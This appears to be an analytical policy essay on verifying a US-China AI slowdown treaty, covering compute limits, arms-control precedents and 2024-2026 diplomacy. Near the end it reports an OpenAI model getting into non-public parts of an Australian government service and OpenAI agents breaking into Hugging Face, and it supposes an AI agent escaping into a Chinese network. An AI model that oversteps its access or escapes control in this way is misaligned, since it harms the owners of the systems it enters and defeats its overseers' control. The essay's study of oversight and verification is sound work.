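Harack and colleagues are less optimistic than AI Frontiers about what can be verified today. They rate rules about what data centres compute as unverifiable now but verifiable after five years of serious effort. One scheme would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and run sensitive checks in a separate data centre that both countries had verified. They rate detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons as very hard to verify even after five years.

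The two assessments are compatible because they assume different levels of access. Harack and colleagues assume that agreements may have to cover militaries and intelligence agencies, which will insist on secrecy, while AI Frontiers assumes that both governments will let inspectors read almost everything. Verification could work sooner if the two countries are willing to show each other more.

*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), written by a self-described non-expert, concludes that with today's verification tools, a treaty to pause training would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres turn back on. An inspector can easily confirm that a building draws almost no power, but a shutdown would be a very expensive way to verify a pause because the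 same data centres serve paying customers.

Tests against determined opponents would be better evidence of whether verification tools work than demonstrations by their makers. Amodo reports that Lucid Computing, a start-up, is running a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods on racks of H100 servers. The team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes.

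Combining methods helps if they fail for different reasons, so a second method adds most when it looks for violations in a different place from the first. Three independent methods that each had a 50% chance of catching a violation would together have an 87.5% chance, well above the 47% required in the earlier example with trade penalties. But a single secret site could evade the registry, the network taps and the resident inspectors, because none of them would cover it.

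### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues combine most of these methods in a full draft treaty. They want to stop progress towards superintelligence, not just slow it, until it is safe to continue, which could take decades. They define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join.

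The draft limits training by the amount of compute:

| Type of training | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Other training above 10^22 FLOP | Allowed with advance approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |

The highest limit is a tenth of the level at which the European Union's AI Act adds duties, and below the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. They set the limit low because better algorithms could produce more capable models with the same computing power. Companies could keep running existing models, and the coalition could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

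Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared, monitored facility. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. By the draft's figures, a cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

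The coalition would track new chips from the factory onwards and could limit how many the world makes each year. Inspectors would continuously monitor declared facilities with cameras, power and network measurements, logs, and reruns of declared jobs. If they could not verify what some chips were doing, the operator would have to turn those chips off.

The treaty would also restrict research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training outside monitored facilities, and more powerful or efficient AI chips. A coalition body would classify each kind of work as either banned or controlled. To enforce this, the two governments could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

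Many readers will find the research ban the hardest part to accept. Scher and colleagues say such bans are normally a bad idea, but argue that a limit on compute alone would fail as algorithms improved. Critics may also fear that governments would use registries of chips and researchers to control their citizens. The reply is that the present race could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence, and that narrow powers and shared oversight would reduce the risk of abuse. That may justify some surveillance, but the danger would not be small in a country where courts cannot restrain the government.

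Another objection is that leaving chips in place makes breakout too easy. A country that expelled the inspectors could start training at once, whereas rebuilding a destroyed chip industry might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter breakout time so that people can keep using today's AI, and rely on other countries detecting a breakout quickly and being willing to act.

A more basic problem is that the draft treaty bans training runs that may be too small to detect. These runs need only about 100 to 300 chips over 100 days, yet Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could find clusters of 1,000 chips and think detection may become quite difficult below 100. The treaty therefore needs domestic police, sales records and whistleblowers as well as satellites. These would help if each government sincerely searched its own country, but much less if a government was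 hiding the chips itself.

The draft's main remedy for that is the challenge inspection, but an inspection needs the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Blocking one would look suspicious, and the other country could still use its own intelligence, but a treaty meant for rivals should not give the accused country a veto.

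Scher and colleagues believed their proposal would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it in 2025, but warned that progress in AI could make it less effective. They conceded that it would give up America's lead, expose sensitive information and impose large costs on industry. They also said that the political will for it did not exist, and suggested starting with smaller steps to build confidence.

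### Better algorithms

A compute limit becomes less strict each year if researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a training run that needs 290 chips today would need 97 next year and 11 in three years, when it would fit in a cluster too small for the draft's registry. A model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today, in a data centre visible from space, would take 10^24 in a little over six years.

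Some improvements come all at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, which is equivalent to roughly two years of normal progress. Negotiators could schedule reductions in the limits to match the average rate of improvement, but the schedule couldn't account for a breakthrough that nobody had told them about.

Research on algorithms is also harder to detect than large-scale training, because a few people can develop an idea on a small cluster and their early work may consist of mathematics. The draft treaty would limit monitored training runs to a list of approved techniques, so an unfamiliar method in one of those runs would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. This could catch a laboratory that used its discovery in a monitored run, but one that held the discovery back until the treaty collapsed would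 leave much less evidence.

### Research done by AI systems

A company could obey an inference-only rule while its chips ran thousands of AI agents that designed better models. The agents' work is inference, so a power sensor would detect no violation, and a proof that the approved model was running would be true. A verifier would have to know what the agents were working on.

The draft by Scher and colleagues mainly controls training, because in August 2025 it was not obvious that existing models could advance AI research much by themselves. They wrote that if AI could substantially automate its own development, governments would also have to control inference, by more invasive means. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, so monitoring training is probably no longer enough by the draft's own standard, though its ban on some kinds of research would still apply to work done by AI.

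AI Frontiers suggests that resident inspectors start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether they are research on capabilities. Inspectors could also cap the compute a company uses for internal inference, limit how long agents work without a person, and forbid agents from starting training runs. The caps on compute and time are easier to check than the purpose of the work, because inspectors can measure compute and time without deciding whether, for example, a program that speeds up a data centre counts as AI research.

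AI agents that do research also make monitoring people less useful. A project that once needed 200 engineers might need ten and a large number of agents, so it would have far fewer potential whistleblowers. Agents leave detailed logs, and an inspector may learn more from these than from interviews. But the logs are useful only if the inspector knows the project exists and the operator has not altered them.

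### Serving users and training at the same time

Modern training includes a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make the successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is ordinary inference. A coding assistant does something similar for customers all day, and the results of their tests can serve as scores. The company can save the attempts and scores and train on them later, perhaps somewhere else.

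Inspectors could check that nobody was updating a model at a data centre by confirming that it stayed the same from week to week. However, the model's outputs could still be used as training data elsewhere. To rule that out, inspectors would need to track data leaving the data centre and restrict what the company could store. Customers would have good reasons to object to foreign inspectors reading their conversations, so these checks would probably have to rely on automated tools or cryptography.

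Negotiators would also have to decide how much of this inference to count. If a company uses 10^25 FLOP serving customers and then 10^23 training on the best answers, whether it has exceeded a limit of 10^24 depends on how much of the inference counts as training. Counting all of it would classify almost every popular AI service as a giant training run, but if only the final step counted, companies could avoid the limit by doing most of the computation for training as customer service.

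Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most technical and political effort into proving that chips run only inference. Such checks could support a global pause on training, and Lui does not want researchers to abandon them. The alternative is to verify that training stays within agreed limits. This is arguably harder technically, but it would allow some training to continue, as any agreement to slow AI development without stopping it must.

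## Secrecy, distrust and the record of past agreements

Good verification tools are of little use if governments will not allow them. Governments often refuse inspections even when they have nothing to hide, because an inspector checking a rival's compliance usually learns other things as well. Washington and Beijing can each point to promises the other has broken, so both are reluctant to make the first concession.

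### Why arms control is so rare

Rivals in an arms race often end up roughly where they started, but poorer, so both could gain by agreeing to stop. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that they seldom do because of a trade-off between transparency and security. Fear of cheating is not a full explanation, since each side could remove the other's fear by letting it inspect anything. Inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

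In their model, a country can try to arm in secret at a cost k. Each attempt succeeds with probability λ, and the rival detects it with probability τ. If the country cares about the future nearly as much as the present, it stays honest when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

Here S is the reward for staying in the deal and G is the advantage from new arms, both compared with the country's position after the deal collapses. If S is 30, G is 100, k is 2 and λ is 0.2, inspectors must detect at least half of all attempts. If arming is easier and λ is 0.3, they must detect about 90%. Suppose any inspection that detects more than 60% of attempts would expose too much. A deal is then possible in the first case but not in the second.

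In this model, if inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected country would lose nothing by being completely open.

Iraq shows how badly the trade-off can turn out. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and Coe and Vaynman argue that he was protecting himself. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but he also lived in them. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003. A refusal by Beijing or Washington to open an AI site would likewise be weak evidence of cheating.

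Countries can verify an agreement without exposing their secrets if they limit only what they can see from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers capped large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They failed to cap armies and air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks were. In AI, the closest equivalent to those warships is a very large data centre.

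### What inspectors could learn in a data centre

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the trade-off to an agreement under which the United States and China would declare all training runs above a set size. To check a declaration, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they connect, how busy they are and what the training involved. The answers would also show how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do military or intelligence work, and how a leading laboratory organises its research.

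The most valuable thing in an inspected building may be the model itself, which, unlike a missile, is a file that an inspector could carry away. At one byte per parameter, a model as large as Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A company can make its files hard to copy, but it cannot stop an inspector from remembering a useful idea. A method that halves the cost of training might take a few minutes to explain.

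The two countries have different secrets to protect. The United States, which is ahead, would risk exposing its weights and methods. China might reveal where it got its chips. Both would also give a rival information that could help it sabotage their data centres. AI Frontiers' proposal to let inspectors read almost everything inside a laboratory would provide the most reassurance but also expose the most sensitive information.

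Better detection technology does not necessarily make verification easier. Daley points out that an AI system able to detect a hidden training run from power and network data could also work out a laboratory's schedule from the same data, perhaps years later. A country that fears this will hand over less data. Its rival will then have more doubts and ask for more access, and domestic opponents of the deal can cite those doubts as proof that nobody can verify the deal.

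Governments decide how much doubt to accept partly on political grounds. In 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to support a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven, and neither number came from seismologists. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

Negotiators can still reduce what inspections reveal. Daley wants "filterability", meaning that the monitoring equipment would report only whether a country had complied, and that the country could check what the equipment had recorded and passed on. Nobody has shown that this would work against a hostile state. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites. A neutral agency could also see everything and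 report only a verdict, but after what the CIA did in Iraq, both sides would worry about spies on its staff.

Some secrets may be worth less than governments assume. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that leading companies in both countries probably already understand the general technical measures of AI progress, so sharing those would be unlikely to change the balance between them. This is plausible for industry-wide figures, but much less so for a laboratory's newest training methods.

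### Which safety work rivals can share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined four kinds of joint work and asked whether each might advance dangerous AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a rival an opening to do harm.

Bucknall and colleagues judged verification research and the writing of shared protocols to be the most suitable areas for cooperation between rival states. Protocols, such as a common standard for reporting AI accidents, mostly set down what both sides already know. Verification research develops ways to test claims about AI systems and usually does nothing to improve the systems themselves. For example, a method for proving how much compute a training run used is little help in training a better model. Each side would also have more confidence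 in a tool it had helped to build. The main danger is that one side could hide a flaw in the tool and use it to fake compliance, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

Shared infrastructure and joint evaluations are harder. Either side could use a shared computing cluster to build more capable models. Testers often need techniques that improve a model's performance to find out the most it can do, and a rival could use a good test of hacking ability as a target for improving its own models. Tests for false or biased answers raise fewer problems. The risks of jointly testing dangerous capabilities are awkward for the two governments, because the Chinese side has suggested such testing.

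The favourable assessment applies to research on verification. Designing an inspection tool with a rival reveals far less than letting the rival use it in a working data centre. Still, joint research helped in 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites and helped their governments agree on how to check limits on testing.

### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is probably the best example of rivals agreeing on inspections. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. These missiles were small and travelled on mobile launchers, so satellites could not reliably track them.

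The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either, since it would have let Soviet inspectors into their most sensitive factories. The negotiators settled for visits to listed sites and permanent monitoring of one missile factory in each country. The Americans devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the Soviet factory was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman write that both governments knew some cheating could escape these checks but thought them good enough. Thirty American inspectors lived beside the factory, in the Russian town of Votkinsk, for thirteen years, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*

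According to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty by June 1991. The right to inspect ended in 2001, although the treaty had no end date. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty with a new cruise missile. American intelligence later said that Russia had developed the banned missile by combining two kinds of lawful test, long flights from a fixed launcher and short flights from a mobile one. Russia denied breaking the treaty and accused the United States of violating it. The United States left in 2019, citing Russia's violation and the missiles of China, which had never been a party to the treaty.

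A ban on a whole class of missiles is easier to check than an AI slowdown, because finding one banned missile proves a violation. A slowdown would leave most chips and models in use, so inspectors would have to judge what they were being used for. Inspectors can also monitor the exits of a missile factory, but similar checks at a data centre would miss a model sent out over a network. The alleged Russian violation is a closer parallel, since an AI company could also combine permitted activities, such as serving customers and small training runs, to get a result a limit was meant to prevent.

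### IAEA safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries which have promised not to build nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material. The countries declare what they have, and inspectors compare the declarations with records, measurements, cameras and seals. Andersson Sundén and colleagues count about 3,000 checks a year at more than 1,300 facilities. The agency did not agree its model for inspections until thirteen years after its founding, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

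Before the Gulf War of 1991, the IAEA looked for undeclared nuclear work at declared facilities but not elsewhere in a country, as the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* explains. Its inspectors visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha twice a year, but the parts Iraq had declared covered little more than a quarter of the site, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1992). After the war, it emerged that Iraq had been running a secret programme all along.

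In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted an Additional Protocol that gives its inspectors wider access. Countries can choose whether to join, and 138 were applying it by December 2021, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Iran began applying it in 2016 and stopped in 2021. The agency can report a violation, but it is up to governments to respond.

An AI agency would face the same problem with undeclared sites, and its job would be harder in other ways. The nuclear treaty lets the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France keep their weapons and choose which civilian facilities to open to inspectors. It mainly restrains countries that agreed not to build nuclear weapons, whereas an AI slowdown would have to restrain the two leading AI powers. The compute needed for a given AI ability also keeps falling, while the amount of uranium needed for a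 bomb changes little. Staffing would be difficult too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put an international inspector's pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The 1972 convention banning biological weapons does not provide for inspections. Britain's draft had included them, but the United States and the Soviet Union took them out. Leitenberg (2014) reports in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the Soviet leadership had approved a huge expansion of its programme at the end of 1971, months before signing. The programme came to include 40 to 50 facilities, at least seven or eight of which stood ready to start making weapons if war approached. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that also developed drugs and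 vaccines.

Western governments had suspicions, especially after a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk that killed more than 60 people and that Moscow blamed on bad meat. Solid evidence came only in October 1989, when the director of a Soviet weapons laboratory defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme but repeatedly denied it. In 1992 his successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme existed and promised to end it, but he left the officials who had run it in place. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

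The Soviet programme gives reason to doubt that whistleblowers would expose a secret AI project. Thousands of people worked in it for well over a decade before one of its directors told the West, so in a police state the chance that any one person reports a secret project in a given year may be far below the 1% assumed earlier.

Large AI projects are easier to find than germ laboratories. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how the overlap between civilian and military technology affects cooperation. Daley uses this work to contrast missile silos, which are distinctive and fixed, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A frontier data centre falls in between, because outsiders can see it but cannot easily tell what it is for. The convention is therefore a better guide to what might happen with small training runs and algorithm research than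 with the biggest data centres.

Commercial secrecy was one obstacle to adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. While governments negotiated in the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections to protect their trade secrets. The United States rejected the resulting text in 2001. AI companies would have at least as much reason to object to inspections.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

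In the 1960s American and Soviet warships bumped into each other, and aircraft made mock attacks on the other side's ships. In 1972 the two navies agreed on rules to stop this. Ships had to keep clear of each other and use agreed signals, and neither side could simulate attacks. Naval attachés passed on complaints, and delegations met every year to review them. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the agreement did not limit the size of either navy.

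The US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea worked well. Within two years, incidents fell from 100 a year to 40, according to *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012). When Soviet ships harassed an American search for a Korean airliner that the Soviets had shot down in 1983, the Americans complained under the agreement and the harassment stopped. A participant told the U.S. Naval Institute that, at one private review, a Soviet admiral admitted that a pilot had broken the rules and said the pilot would be punished.

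The yearly IncSea meeting continued even when relations were bad. In *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, Winkler (2022) writes that American officials considered postponing it in 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and a series of incidents in the Barents Sea. A Pentagon lawyer argued that the meeting was the place to complain about violations, so the delegation went to Moscow but declined the lavish entertainment.

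The agreement had advantages that a slowdown would lack. Captains could see whether the other side was complying, neither navy wanted a collision, and neither side had to give up power. It is a good model for reporting AI accidents but offers little evidence about whether rivals would accept limits on their strength.

An incidents-at-sea agreement between the United States and China would have had gaps. Pedrozo, a retired American naval captain who opposed such an agreement, noted that Chinese civilian agencies had done most of the recent harassment of American ships, and that rules for navies would not cover those agencies. An AI agreement that bound only government projects would have a similar gap, since private companies do most frontier work.

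### The cyber pledge and the unanswered calls

The closest precedent between the two countries is a promise about hacking. In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies' benefit. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying. It came with regular meetings between ministers and a hotline for cybercrime, but no inspections.

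The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that successful intrusions by China-based groups had fallen from more than 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten. But the decline had begun in 2014, before the pledge, around the time the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking. Washington had also threatened sanctions shortly before Xi's visit. In late 2018 American officials said China was breaking the pledge, and prosecutors charged two men with stealing business secrets in association with China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing denied the accusation.

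The episode suggests that China responds to pressure and evidence, at least for a while. It also shows the weakness of a rule that depends on motive. The pledge banned stealing a design for a company but not ordinary spying for the army, and an investigator who found a theft might not know which it was. A promise to use AI agents for commercial work but not for AI research would have the same weakness.

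Hotlines between the United States and China have a poor record. The two countries signed an agreement on military safety at sea in 1998. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island, and American officials spent hours trying to reach someone in Beijing. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for eleven days. The two defence ministries set up a telephone link in 2008. But in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defence minister refused a call from the Pentagon. His ministry said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere.

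Beijing has also cut off talks deliberately. It cancelled meetings between military commanders after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, and it suspended talks on nuclear arms in 2024 over American arms sales to the island. Chinese officials tend to see such contacts as a result of good relations, while Americans want them most when relations are bad. The Chinese also object that rules for safer encounters make it easier for American forces to keep operating near China's coast. Washington contributed to the problem too, by keeping sanctions on China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, who refused to meet his American counterpart in 2023 while they were in place.

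An AI hotline would still be useful for accidents that frighten both governments, even if Beijing might not answer it. But a slowdown that relied on the hotline to settle accusations of cheating would be at risk of failing as soon as the two countries quarrelled over Taiwan.

### Each side's grounds for doubt

Americans can cite other broken promises. On the day of the cyber pledge, Xi said China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, but within three years it had reportedly installed missiles there. China calls its installations defensive. In a January 2020 trade deal, China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years. The economist Chad Bown calculated that it bought none of the extra amount, though the pandemic disrupted trade.

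China never agreed to obey American export controls, so chip smuggling is weak evidence of whether Beijing keeps its word, but it does show that large numbers of chips can go missing from official records. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with 140,000 as its central figure. If all 140,000 were H100s, they could finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about seven months.

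Chinese officials complain that American restrictions keep growing whatever China does. Washington introduced broad controls on AI chips in October 2022 and tightened them in 2023 and 2024. In May 2025, a day after the two countries announced a truce on tariffs, the Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's AI chips could break American rules. Beijing said this undermined the truce. That September, two weeks after another round of talks, the department extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. China responded with sweeping controls on rare earths. After Trump and Xi met in October, Washington suspended the September extension for a year and Beijing did the same with its rare earth controls.

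Beijing can also doubt that any American commitment will outlast a president. The United States has abandoned the Iran deal and the INF Treaty, and it has left the Paris climate agreement twice. An older grievance is that Washington said in 1982 that it intended to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan gradually, but the sales have continued. American officials reply that the promise depended on China pursuing a peaceful solution.

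American policy can also be hard to interpret even when it moves in China's favour. On December 8, 2025, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network smuggling Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips to China. The same day, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China.

### How much trust a deal would need

Enemies have often made agreements without trusting each other. The Soviet Union kept to the rules at sea because collisions were dangerous for its own ships, and both sides could see what happened. Wagman uses the same reasoning to propose an AI pact.

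Sceptics answer that governments do not always act on the evidence they have. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) accuses Washington of keeping to agreements long after its opponents have stopped, in order to protect the process. The INF Treaty gives this some support, since the United States withdrew five years after it first publicly accused Russia of a violation. But it spent part of that time trying to bring Russia back into compliance, and leaving immediately would have removed the treaty's limits altogether.

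Even with good evidence and a willingness to act on it, each government would have to trust the other on a few things that instruments cannot verify. One is that the leaders who sign can control their own agencies. Leitenberg found that Soviet military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev about the germ weapons programme, and a Chinese or American president might not know everything an intelligence agency does with AI. Another is that inspectors will not use what they learn for sabotage. Each side would also need some confidence that the other would not treat every ambiguous reading as an excuse to leave the agreement.

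The hardest thing to guarantee is that one government will keep its side of a deal once the other has already kept its own. If China paused a training run in return for chip licences, Washington could revoke the licences the following month. Beijing would notice at once, but it would already have lost the training time. The two governments could limit such losses by taking turns making small concessions, each checking that the other had kept its side before giving up more. Some concessions cannot be split up this way. A country that reveals a training method or the location of a military data centre cannot take the information back, so inspections that expose such things would require far more trust than a count of chips.

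## What the two governments have agreed so far

No public agreement between the United States and China commits either country to slow AI development. Since 2024 the two governments have agreed to talk about the risks of AI, to warn each other of serious incidents, and to keep people involved in decisions about nuclear weapons and major military operations. None of this is in a treaty. Most of it appears only in summaries that the two governments wrote separately after meetings, and either could abandon it without notice.

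### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to open government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a National Security Council official and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American side. The National Security Council official, Tarun Chhabra, later joined Anthropic and gave the 2025 Senate testimony on chip controls. China sent officials from the foreign ministry department that handles North America.

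The two sides made no commitments in Geneva. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions. They held no second round before Biden left office, and the channel lapsed under Trump. Asia Society blames this mainly on staffing, saying the diplomats who ran the talks had neither the technical skill to judge frontier models nor authority over them. That may be part of it, but Trump was also revoking Biden's AI policies and had little reason to continue the talks.

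In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement, which was not legally binding and included no means of verification. It required no change from the United States, whose policy since 2022 had been to keep a person involved in such decisions. The statement covers only the decision itself, so both countries can still use AI to interpret radar warnings or recommend targets to the person who decides. Beijing had suspended nuclear arms talks that summer, which left no obvious forum for working out the details.

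Even so, an Asia Society analysis written between the 2026 Beijing and Washington summits called the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

### The Beijing summit and the doubts that followed

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. The Chinese government announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Asia Society noted that Washington issued no matching statement. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) used the more general phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Bessent had said in Beijing that the two sides were discussing guardrails, so the Americans were not denying that talks were planned, but neither government had published an agenda.

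Fudan University (2026) judged that the summit had helped move AI into a "more pragmatic framework" for dialogue. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the American specialists were less sure what the new channels would achieve.

In July, Reuters reported plans for the talks. Asia Times (2026) reported that the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property were likely to top the agenda when Xi visited Washington in September. Discussing intellectual property suited Washington better than Beijing, since it would cover the distillation that American companies complain about.

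Bessent met Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's visit and concentrated on setting up a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). In early September there had been good reason to doubt that the talks would achieve anything, or even take place, because the two governments were quarrelling over distillation, China's commerce ministry was threatening countermeasures, and an account linked to Chinese state television had set conditions for "substantive" talks. The ministry later said that the two countries had held their "first dialogue" on AI during their latest trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). It was the first under the trade talks, and officials had already met in Geneva two years earlier.

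One advantage of holding the dialogue inside the trade talks is that the negotiators, who already bargain over tariffs, could in principle trade a concession on AI for one on something else. But Asia Society points out that the Treasury does not usually have a major role in AI policy and that Bessent's small staff will be stretched. The AI talks could also easily collapse if the trade truce broke down.

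### Two texts from Washington

Xi was in Washington from September 23 to 25 and met Trump at the White House on the 24th. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Xi repeated his call for human control of AI in his opening remarks. According to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026), Xi also said the two countries should each develop their strengths rather than guard against each other, and Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that they should keep talking.

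The White House published its account late on September 25 in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's State Council published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews quotes the passages on AI from both.

| | White House text | State Council text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
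| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |

The White House also said that Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. The Chinese text does not use the new name. When Bessent gave a speech about the "SI" dialogue in November, Chinese state media described the dialogue as one on artificial intelligence in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026).

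This difference matters less than it seems, because Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, not for machines that far surpass people. The two governments had not begun to negotiate over the kind of system that MIRI's draft treaty would ban, though a reader who saw only the American text might think they had. Still, the White House announced agreement on a word that China then did not use. When two governments write separate summaries, they can disagree about much more than a name without the public noticing.

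The two texts match closely in substance, and both promise very little. The governments agreed to "exchange views", which they could do indefinitely without changing any policy. They also agreed to set up an incident channel but gave no deadline. Neither passage mentions the speed of development, training limits or a pause.

ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) discusses a meeting that launched the AI dialogue but left the wider competition over technology unresolved. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who supported dialogue but warned that it "cannot be allowed to drift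 toward global governance".

### What the incident channel would cover

Bessent has said the channel should let either government quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its models. But the public statements do not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

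Before the September summit, the United States had proposed alerts only for incidents that threaten national security. In June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal exercise, and in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Neither accident harmed China, so under the US proposal Washington could reasonably say that it did not have to report them. Beijing would probably want to hear about both, because they are some evidence of how well American companies control their systems.

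The channel would mainly help in a crisis if the threshold for reporting were high. A low threshold would give each government a regular record of the other's accidents and near misses, which would be much more useful for deciding whether AI development needs to slow down. But a low threshold is much harder to agree on, since companies and governments prefer to keep embarrassing accidents secret.

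Even a crisis channel needs some shared rules. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack common criteria for when to notify each other and a common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. If an American company's AI agent escaped into a Chinese network, for example, Chinese officials might think the NSA was responsible, and a quick warning would help only if they believed it.

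### The November round and the Shenzhen meeting

On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping "human judgment firmly in command". China's public summary of the September agreement listed neither subject, according to EconoTimes. Sharing test methods could make releases safer, but a laboratory could do it without slowing work on its next model.

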